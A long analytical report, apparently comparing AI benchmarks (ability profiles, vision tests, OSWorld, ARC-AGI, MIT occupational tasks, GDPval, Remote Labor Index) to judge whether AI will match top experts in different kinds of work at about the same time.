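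| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of GPT-5's 43 missing points, 16 are for long-term memory, so perception does not appear to be the only exception. Another 16 involve seeing or hearing, with 10 for those two abilities themselves and 6 for the parts of working memory that use images, sounds or a combination of formats. The remaining 11 are mostly for speed, where many of the tests also depend on images, sound or moving a pointer.

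The memory tests check, for example, whether a model can remember a grocery list, a story it read yesterday or a format that a user requested last week. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of memory storage. It also lost all 4 points for hallucination because it often states false information. These weaknesses matter in ordinary jobs. The financial administrator in Toner's example has learned over the years which colleague can approve an exception, and a model that forgets everything between sessions would have to relearn this each time.

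Developers can work around a model's poor memory by giving it a large amount of text each time or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with this argument. Astra learned the games much better when it could keep its reasoning between moves, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that what it learned disappeared when the run ended.

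As with the ability to learn, one advance in memory could bring AI to expert level in many lagging fields at about the same time. AI would still have reached expert level much earlier in mathematics and short programming tasks, which need little long-term memory.

### What it would take to close the gaps

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, estimate how hard each of the missing points would be to gain. Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. He and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough for hearing, speed, working memory and most of vision. They also think hallucination is manageable, because Anthropic's models made things up far less often than GPT-5, which did so on more than 30 per cent of the questions in one test.

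They also think that apparent reasoning errors are often errors of perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of the puzzle than when they saw it. If they are right, GPT-5 lost some of its 3 reasoning points because of poor vision, and memory is even more clearly its main non-perceptual weakness.

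Long-term memory is the only ability that Khoja and Hiscott say needs a breakthrough. They compare this breakthrough to the step that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, which was a large advance but didn't require a new kind of AI. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need at least half the points for memory storage, since a score of zero there limits the total to 90. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

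The total score can hide such a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averages because they let strong abilities compensate for weak ones, and proposes calculating the score under a range of assumptions about how much compensation to allow. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57 per cent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is zero because it scored zero for memory storage. The claim about crossing dates resembles the stricter calculation, since it requires AI to match experts in every field.

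Few newer scores exist to show whether the weak abilities are catching up. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, another 2026 paper, also relies on the original table. The AGI Society reviewed the evidence on Astra and, according to Diario TI, found no comparable tests for some abilities, which leaves open whether Astra has those abilities.

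Two models are too few for a forecast. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and gained 7 points in reasoning. If each ability kept improving at its own pace, reasoning would gain the remaining 3 points in about a year, vision would take three and a half years, and memory storage would never improve. But the version of GPT-4 in the table couldn't process images or sound, so much of the progress in vision and hearing came from adding those abilities. Memory could improve just as suddenly if developers found a method that worked.

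Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes that researchers give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same new, unpublished tests of each ability, then see where the AI falls in the human distribution. This would put all the abilities on a common scale. But it would reveal little about how AI compares with top experts, because a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include about one person from the top 0.1 per cent in each ability.

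### Comparisons with practising experts

Margondai and colleagues' review collects tests that specialists have taken, so it allows a partial check on these results. Where AI has overtaken specialists, it has typically gone from well below their level to at or above it within one or two years. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the time limit.

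Once AI gets fairly close to top human experts in a field, it catches up in one or two years. The time between catching up in one field and in another also depends on when AI gets close in each. The one-to-two-year figure comes only from fields where AI has already caught up, so it leaves out any field where progress has stalled.

Some reports of AI surpassing experts are weaker evidence than they seem. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. But the physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them search for information or consult colleagues. Specialists with normal access to both would be a fairer comparison. Many of the most impressive results also come from the companies that built the systems, although outside judges certified the 2025 mathematics result.

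Within a single field, whether AI or human experts do better can depend on the time allowed. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. This comparison is from 2024, and newer agents can work productively for much longer, but a claim that AI matches experts still needs to specify the length of the task.

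Margondai and colleagues find that people keep their advantage in physical work, unfamiliar problems, awareness of their own mistakes, learning from little experience, and long tasks that require high reliability. Of these, only physical work is clearly outside the claim. Their evidence on unfamiliar problems is the most out of date, since it includes a test from 2023 and results on abstract puzzles from 2025, before Astra. The evidence on learning is consistent with the zero for memory storage. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The models also tend to lose old skills when developers train them on new ones.

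The OECD's indicators, which are older, also suggest that AI has weaknesses outside perception. Each indicator has five levels, and the highest generally describes performance comparable to people's. The OECD's experts rated AI at about level 3 in language, knowledge and vision, 2 to 3 in metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and reasoning), and 2 in social interaction. In problem solving, language models could understand questions in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but could reliably handle only level 1 problems.

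These levels can't be converted into dates. Level 3 in language and level 3 in vision may not be equally far from human performance, and different experts wrote each scale. The social scale also gives credit for having a body, which is irrelevant to remote work. Most of the evidence comes from models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and some of the top levels now look easy. The OECD's example of level 5 metacognition is an assistant that finds a file whose name refers to an eclipse, decides whether an approximate match is good enough, and emails it to a colleague.

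### The spreads compared

Each comparison implies a different spread, partly because each uses a different human standard.

| Comparison | Human standard | Early crossing | Late crossing | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four abilities | Domain experts | Science questions, 2023 or 2024 | Fluid intelligence, spring 2027 | 2 to 4 years |
| Four abilities | Top performers | Science questions, 2023 or 2024 | Fluid intelligence, mid-2028 | 4 to 5 years |
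| METR, nine domains | Equal task length, 50% success | Software and mathematics | Operating a computer | 21 to 27 months |
| METR, if horizons differ 1,000-fold | Equal task length, 50% success | Leading tasks | Lagging tasks | 40 months |
| Ten abilities | Well-educated adult | Mathematics, by August 2025 | Score above 95, end of 2028 (Khoja's median) | At least 3 years |

The range for the four-ability model depends on whether AI overtook experts in science in 2023, as the model implies, or in late 2024, as the GPQA scores suggest. The last ability in which AI overtakes experts is fluid intelligence, which is measured mostly with visual puzzles. If these puzzles count as perceptual, the comparison is between science and agentic work instead, and the spread is still two to four years if AI overtakes committees of experts in mid-2027. Leaving out science makes a bigger difference, because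 the projected dates for overtaking experts in agentic work and in fluid intelligence are less than a year apart.

All these comparisons omit fields that lack good tests, such as management, so the true spread between the dates when AI matches experts in different fields could be wider than any of them shows. Faster progress would narrow the spread, but only by making AI match experts sooner in the remaining fields. AI passed the experts on GPQA by December 2024, and in the Lab's projections it had still not reached domain experts in agentic work at the end of August 2026. If answering science questions counts as its own field, the spread is already at least 20 months, however fast AI improves from here. A defender of the single-event view could reply that GPQA is more like chess than a profession, and that the relevant date is when AI matches scientists at research.

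## Vision and computer use as the exception

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform as well as an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He thought evolution explained the difference. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is much newer and people are still slow at it, so their performance is easier for a machine to match.

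Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and it still holds for robots, which succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI. But the argument applies to more than the senses. Evolution also gave people good memories for places and events, a sense of one another's intentions, and the ability to learn from one bad experience. If the oldest human abilities are the hardest for machines, AI should lag in some of these too.

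### How an image reaches a language model

A language model processes lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, so developers have to convert an image into the same form. In the usual design, a separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a small connecting layer converts them into a form the language model can use. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, suspected that this design causes errors because the encoder processes the image without access to the question. A person asked whether two lines touch, by contrast, can look again at the place where they come close.

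The researchers tested four leading 2024 models on seven simple tasks with lines, circles and grids. In one task, the model had to say whether two bent lines crossed zero, one or two times. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time. GPT-4o scored 41.6 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, scored 75.4 per cent. Toner pointed out that models of this generation were already answering about half of the PhD-level questions in GPQA. She thought her three-year-old could probably count the crossings within a year.

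In two small open models, the encoder passed on the information needed to answer, but the language model failed to use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output, and it solved the line-crossing task and a similar one about circles with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than ordinary ones. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) reports that models did better on simple geometry when they first described the image in words and then answered from the description, but counting did not improve significantly.

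If the same is true of larger models, developers may be able to fix much of the weakness with more training on visual questions, without inventing a better encoder.

### Simple visual judgement since 2024

Later tests still found large gaps between models and people, including children. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten kinds of task that six- and seven-year-olds can do, such as tracking and telling shapes apart, and found that larger models did not consistently do better. Stanford HAI cites ClockBench, which tests whether a model can read an analog clock.

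| Test | People | Best AI system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with lines and shapes (2024) | 100% expected, not measured | 77.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| KidVis (January 2026) | 95.3 (children aged 6 to 7) | 67.3 (GPT-5) |
| ClockBench (2026) | About 90% | 50.6% (GPT-5.4) |

The three tests use different tasks, so the falling scores don't mean that AI vision got worse. Researchers also design tests like these around things that models are known to do badly. *BabyVision* (2026) likewise concentrates its 388 questions on visual skills that children have before they can read. The results show that the weakness was real at the start of 2026. They don't show how much it matters at work, because few people there need an AI for tasks like reading a clock.

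A weakness in locating things would matter more, and the newest models still seem to have it. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. At a low reasoning setting, the model scored 84.7 per cent at transcribing text in images but only 46.5 per cent at marking where the text was. The 2024 models had a similar problem. They could read a word and recognise a red circle, but often couldn't tell which letter the circle was around.

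### Scans, video and physical prediction

The perceptual exception is hard to apply to a whole profession such as medicine. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes AI as superhuman at differential diagnosis (working out which of several diseases best explains a patient's symptoms), but he thinks language models read medical images too poorly to replace doctors. He gives no scores for this, and he was writing around the time of GPT-5.2, several models ago. If he is right, AI could match experts at diagnosis well before it matches them at reading images. A supporter of the single-event view would count only the diagnosis, because that view excludes perceptual work.

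Models have been tested against people less on video, partly because, as METR found, the length of a clip is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Computer use provides some indirect evidence. In the tests described below, the models work from still screenshots, with a three-second pause after each action, so they miss any movement in between. In one task, a pop-up window keeps moving around a hotel booking page, and the button may be somewhere else by the time the model clicks.

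Stanford HAI reports that Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates video, could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without training on either. But generating a convincing video of a cap floating in water doesn't show that a model can correctly predict where a particular ball will land. VPCT tests physical prediction from pictures, but the four-ability model combines it with abstract puzzles in its fluid-intelligence scale, so the model gives no separate date for physical prediction.

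### Short and long jobs on a computer

Among perceptual tasks, computer use is where AI has improved most clearly against a human baseline. OSWorld consists of short tasks in ordinary programs, and people complete about 72 per cent of them. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives a median human time of 112 seconds per task and a best AI score of 42.5 per cent in May 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the best score reached 66.3 per cent by the end of that year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists the best system at 90.2 per cent in August 2026. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent without a text description of the screen or the option of writing code.

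AI therefore passed the human baseline on these short tasks in about the first half of 2026. The date is approximate because the newer scores come from a revised version of the benchmark. Even Ho, who had stressed how far computer use lagged, was slightly too optimistic in expecting scores above 85 per cent by the end of 2025.

Longer jobs are much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It must read the instructions, find the right amounts among messy receipts, check them against a bank account and an earlier claim, and deal with a new email that arrives halfway through.

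The graders check each task against about 27 requirements on average. Full completion is the share of tasks that meet every requirement. Partial credit is the average share of available points earned, so a model can score well on it without fully completing any task. Epoch AI uses full completion in its benchmark chart, while OpenAI's 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is partial credit.

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
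|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-developer of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Steel.dev, which collects these scores, warns against ranking systems across different versions of the test. Astra's score also covers only the tasks that run offline, which are 82 of the 108, according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

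The two measures together show how far a system gets on the jobs it doesn't finish. If *F* is full completion and *P* is partial credit, its average credit on unfinished tasks is

$$u = \frac{P-F}{1-F}$$

On this measure, Opus 4.8 scores 43 per cent and Fable 5.1 scores 62 per cent. A partly finished task, such as an incomplete expense claim, may save someone time, but it can't be used until the rest is done. These longer jobs have no crossing date because the developers published no human success rate, although they had two people complete each task to make sure it was possible.

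The claim also has conditions on speed and cost, and AI is closer to meeting those. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it finished. An expert paid $50 an hour would cost $80 for the median task, so even at $350, Opus 4.8 was within Greenblatt's factor of five. Simular, another company that helped develop the benchmark, reports that its own agent costs $15.70 per attempt and fully completes 28 per cent of tasks, or about $56 for each finished task.

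### Why the long jobs fail

Poor vision doesn't seem to be the main reason AI fails at long computer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 labels 45 of its 108 tasks as needing visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding an object in a design program. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on these tasks than it did overall, earning 51.2 per cent partial credit against 49.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse on them, with 43.9 per cent against about 49 per cent overall.

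GPT-5.5 may have done well partly because it mostly avoided using the screen. It spent 78 per cent of its effort writing code, editing files and calling other programs directly. This is a legitimate way to do most office work, so an AI may not need vision for a task that a person does by sight.

The developers examined failed attempts and found that the models usually managed individual clicks and edits, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They did worst where they had to recover information that the instructions left out and keep it up to date. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks under 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes.

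Perception still caused some of the failures, and locating things on the screen was the models' most common activity. A poor click can also do more damage when the model fails to identify what went wrong. Toner describes an experiment in which Gemini ran an online T-shirt shop and reported that the publish button had stopped working. Gemini was actually missing the button, which a person with an unreliable mouse would have worked out within a minute.

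### What the ARC puzzles test

The ARC-AGI puzzles look like tests of vision, and AI has improved at them quickly. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 95.0 per cent in September 2026, although the second figure is OpenAI's own.

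AI has also improved quickly at the games of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent around the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and Astra later reached 62.7 per cent on the standard software.

A supporter of the single-event view can leave these puzzles out if they mainly test vision. However, testers usually give a language model the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, so the model's vision encoder isn't involved. The model still has to recover shapes from the digits, which a person would find very hard, so the format may hide some spatial difficulty. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, describes the first two versions on its *Leaderboard* page as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". It designed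 the third to test exploration, building a model of the surroundings, setting goals and planning.

The errors on ARC-AGI-3 also look more like reasoning errors. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often noticed what an action had changed but drew the wrong general rule from it. In other cases, they mistook a new game for one from their training or completed a level without learning how the game worked.

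Memory also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress it when it grew too long. With those settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. Its view of the game hadn't improved, so vision can't have been holding it back.

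The ARC results therefore mostly reflect reasoning and memory, so they can't be treated as a perceptual exception to the claim. They also give the claim some support, because AI went from almost total failure to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2 in sixteen months. A large gap in ability today needn't mean a long delay.

### Whether vision is the main laggard

There is a good case that vision is AI models' main weakness. Models that can solve research problems in mathematics have done worse than six-year-olds at visual tracking and at telling shapes apart. Poor vision can also be mistaken for poor reasoning, as Khoja and Hiscott found with Raven's matrices.

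Fixing vision could also bring many kinds of work within AI's reach at the same time. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. In his example, AI could already summarise a book well, but it had to build presentation slides by writing code, and the slides looked dull. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, an AI could produce each slide as a finished picture. Developers have an incentive to look for such weaknesses, and Anthropic lists computer use among the largest improvements from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

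But Mollick also lists many weaknesses other than vision. He thinks language models are too agreeable to replace therapists and still make up too much for work that has to be completely accurate. He considers their inability to learn new tasks permanently a major source of unevenness, and thinks it may be harder to fix than researchers expect. GPT-5's ten-ability profile and Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores also gave little evidence that perception is the only exception.

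On this evidence, vision is one of several weaknesses, and probably not the most important one on long computer tasks. Leaving out perceptual work narrows the spread of dates at which AI matches experts only if perceptual work comes last. Suppose AI matches experts at programming today, at perceptual work in two years and at long projects in three. The spread is three years with or without perceptual work. If perceptual work took five years instead, leaving it out would cut the spread from five years to three.

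### How much remote work needs vision

The exception also reduces the amount of work the claim covers. Ho cites an estimate that about 35 per cent of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. If 42 per cent of those needed visual or spatial precision, as in OSWorld 2.0, the claim would cover only about 20 per cent of all tasks. That figure is probably too low, because OSWorld 2.0 deliberately draws its tasks from work in graphical programs, and over 40 per cent of them come from creative production, research and education. Agents' Last Exam lists graphical software as the main tool in only 34 per cent of its public tasks.

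A task isn't perceptual just because it requires a graphical program. Buttons and menus exist because they suit people, and an AI can often do the same work through code. The expense claim, for example, goes through a visual portal, but the hard part is finding the right information and noticing that it has changed. If every task with a graphical interface were exempt, the prediction would cover little office work.

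Other remote work depends on vision however the AI opens the file. A graphic designer has to judge whether a layout looks right, and an engineer has to see from a drawing that two parts won't fit together. Reading documents is harder to classify as perceptual or non-perceptual. Claude Fable 5 scored only 29.8 per cent on questions about dense professional PDFs, according to Agentpedia, a secondary source. Some of those errors presumably come from misreading a chart or table, and others from misunderstanding what it means. People in finance, law and engineering spend much of their time reading such documents, so the claim covers much less work if that reading counts as perceptual.

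Researchers can test whether an AI's remaining difficulty with a job is perceptual by giving it the job twice, once with the original images and once with an accurate written description of them. If it matches the experts only with the description, the difficulty is perceptual. The single-event view would then be right about the AI's other abilities, but an employer would still have to pay someone to describe the images.

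## Tests on real occupational tasks

Occupational tests take tasks that people do at work and measure how often AI does them well enough. In an early test from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working with GPT-4 available and the others without AI. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, introduced the phrase "jagged frontier".

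On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants who used it finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated over 40 per cent higher. The researchers designed another assignment, which involved reconciling spreadsheet figures with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would go wrong. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on it than those without.

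The experiment measured how AI changed people's work, so it is weak evidence of when AI alone will match them. A single task, chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it, also can't show how uneven AI's abilities are. More recent studies test AI working alone on many more tasks.

### Six thousand tasks and a nine-point scale

The broadest of these studies is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. It started from the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 identified 11,768 tasks in which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. For each of these tasks, GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words each and checked that every scenario contained all the necessary information and needed only a text reply.

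The researchers gave these scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. They recruited raters online who had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. Each rater first confirmed that the scenario was realistic, then scored five models' answers without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 per cent of the data they first collected, mostly because of careless or contradictory responses. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

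Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of it.

| Score | Meaning | Answers at this level or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | All |
| 4 to 6 | Useful after editing | Not given |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient as it stands | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Superior to an average worker's | 27.0% |

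"Superior" therefore means better than an average worker. Since 9 is the top of the scale, a rater could not record that an answer was as good as the best specialist's, and someone with six months' experience might not have recognised such an answer. The study can help date when AI matches ordinary workers, but this report is about when it will match top experts in different kinds of work.

### Success and task length

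Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether AI overtakes workers in "crashing waves" or "rising tides". In a crashing wave, AI goes from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them within a short time. In a rising tide, it improves at short and long tasks together. To find out which was happening, they fitted a curve to the ratings. If *p* is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, and *T* is the number of minutes the task takes a person, then

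$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10}T$$

The coefficient −0.27 determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the data behind METR's time horizons, which come from software and research tasks, and got −1.08, a steeper decline. The table shows what each slope implies if the success rate on one-hour tasks is the same.

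| Time a person needs | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

The MIT curve is flat enough to resemble a rising tide, and Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why METR's is steeper. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, which was still −0.99. Raters' estimates of task length were imprecise, but they would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. The researchers think the difference most likely comes from the kind of work. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, and a long one may contain many steps that all have to be correct.

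The test format may also have made long tasks easier. A job that takes a person several weeks usually involves finding information, waiting for colleagues and correcting earlier mistakes. A version that fits into a 150-word scenario and a 700-word answer leaves out much of this. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84 per cent of answers were shorter than 600 words, so the length limit seldom got in the way, but this doesn't address what the scenarios left out.

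A flat curve also makes high reliability hard to reach. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent to over 70 per cent. But throughout that period, they reached 80 per cent only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

Newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks. So if developers had only made their models bigger, progress would probably have been less even.

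### Differences between occupations

AI could improve evenly across task lengths without improving evenly across occupations. For example, it could do as well on ten-hour tasks as on ten-minute tasks in both law and accounting, yet be years further ahead in one field than the other. The claim that AI will match top experts across fields at about the same time depends on the comparison between fields.

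Mertens and colleagues report success rates for 22 families of occupations. These are averages over all 41 models, old and new.

| Family of occupations | Minimally sufficient or better |
|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% |
| Business and finance | 55.6% |
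| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

Repair work comes first because the study includes only its text tasks, such as writing inspection reports, and not the physical repairs, which an AI that writes good reports still can't do.

The researchers also found that newer models brought broadly similar improvements in most families. That is better evidence for the single-event view than a correlation between benchmarks, because it concerns rates of progress on work that resembles people's jobs. It is even possible to estimate a spread from it. Going from 60 to 70 per cent in fifteen months means that the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, grew by about 42 per cent a year. If the odds grow at that rate in every family, the delay in years between family *A* and family *B* reaching the same success rate is

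$$T_B - T_A = \frac{1}{\ln 1.42}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}\right)$$

Legal tasks would be about 2.3 years behind repair tasks, and science about 13 months behind office support. Management, computing, business and engineering would all come within about five weeks of one another, which conflicts with the expectation that AI will master programming long before management.

These delays are rough estimates, because the legal figure comes from only 600 ratings and the families differ in task length. More importantly, the calculation uses the same success rate for every occupation, but employers may tolerate more errors in some kinds of work than in others. If AI were good enough for office support at an 80 per cent success rate but needed 95 per cent for legal work, the two would be about six years apart on the same assumptions.

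The selection of tasks probably also makes the spread look smaller. GPT-4 removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks before the study began. Many of those were physical, but it also removed any cognitive task that seemed unsuitable for a language model, and AI may catch up last on those tasks. The scenarios also leave out any work that requires opening files, using software or talking to people over several days.

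### The 2030 projections

Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to reach the following success rates on most of the study's tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The range depends on how long the task takes a person.

| Standard | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 88 to 97% |
| Average worker | 85 to 96% |
| Better than an average worker | 78 to 91% |

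Near-perfect results at the average worker's level might take until 2035. Mertens and colleagues treat all these figures as an upper bound on the pace of progress, because they think developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, so the projection doesn't account for any acceleration since then. It also depends on the shape of the curve near 100 per cent, where there is little data, although another plausible curve gave similar results.

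Even in the best case for 2030, AI could take much longer to match top experts. An AI that beats the average lawyer nine times out of ten might still lose to the best lawyers most of the time. In an interview for Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens also warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. The models received all the information they needed, but in a real firm that information may be incomplete, scattered or legally restricted.

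### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses a higher human standard and requires finished pieces of work. It covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US output and, in each sector, the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors, private detectives and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

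In one task, the supervisor of a detective agency has to write a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' reports and some images. Another expert then compares the AI's version with a professional's, without being told which is which, and can call a tie. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each comparison takes over an hour.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. The best score has since risen quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gave it as 74 per cent in February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

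Counting ties together with wins makes parity look closer than it is. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of its comparisons, tied 14 per cent and lost 26 per cent. Two equally good professionals who tied 14 per cent of the time would each win 43 per cent, for a combined score of 57 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro's combined score was well above that, at 74 per cent, but Opus 4.1 was probably further below parity than its score suggests. Graders are also inconsistent, since two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

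The professionals in GDPval are experienced, but they aren't the top one in a thousand. If the best people in an occupation would beat a typical professional in 90 per cent of comparisons, an AI that wins 60 per cent is better than the typical professional but still well short of the best. To measure that gap, OpenAI would need to have the best people do the same tasks and find graders able to recognise the difference.

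Results varied considerably by field. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models were near parity with human experts in government, retail and wholesale trade when GDPval came out, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* described Claude as about as good as a human at government work. Results also varied by type of document, with Claude doing best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, and GPT-5 on plain text. Models did best on tasks under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks got longer, perhaps because a longer GDPval task requires a more elaborate product.

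The models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work usable but worse than the professional's. They rated about 29 per cent of the losses bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 per cent that could have done serious harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis.

A model that is better overall doesn't always do better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval with an AI judge. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo scale used in chess, which means Astra would win about 44 per cent of their comparisons. But Astra scored higher than Sol on two other tests of office work. Astra took an average of 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored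 lower on GDPval because it did less work on each task.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the website Upwork supplied work they had already done for clients, and the developers kept 240 projects. They excluded physical work and anything that required talking to the client or waiting a long time for results. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost clients an average of $633.

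Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The first results were very low. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.5 per cent for Manus (the best agent), 2.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.

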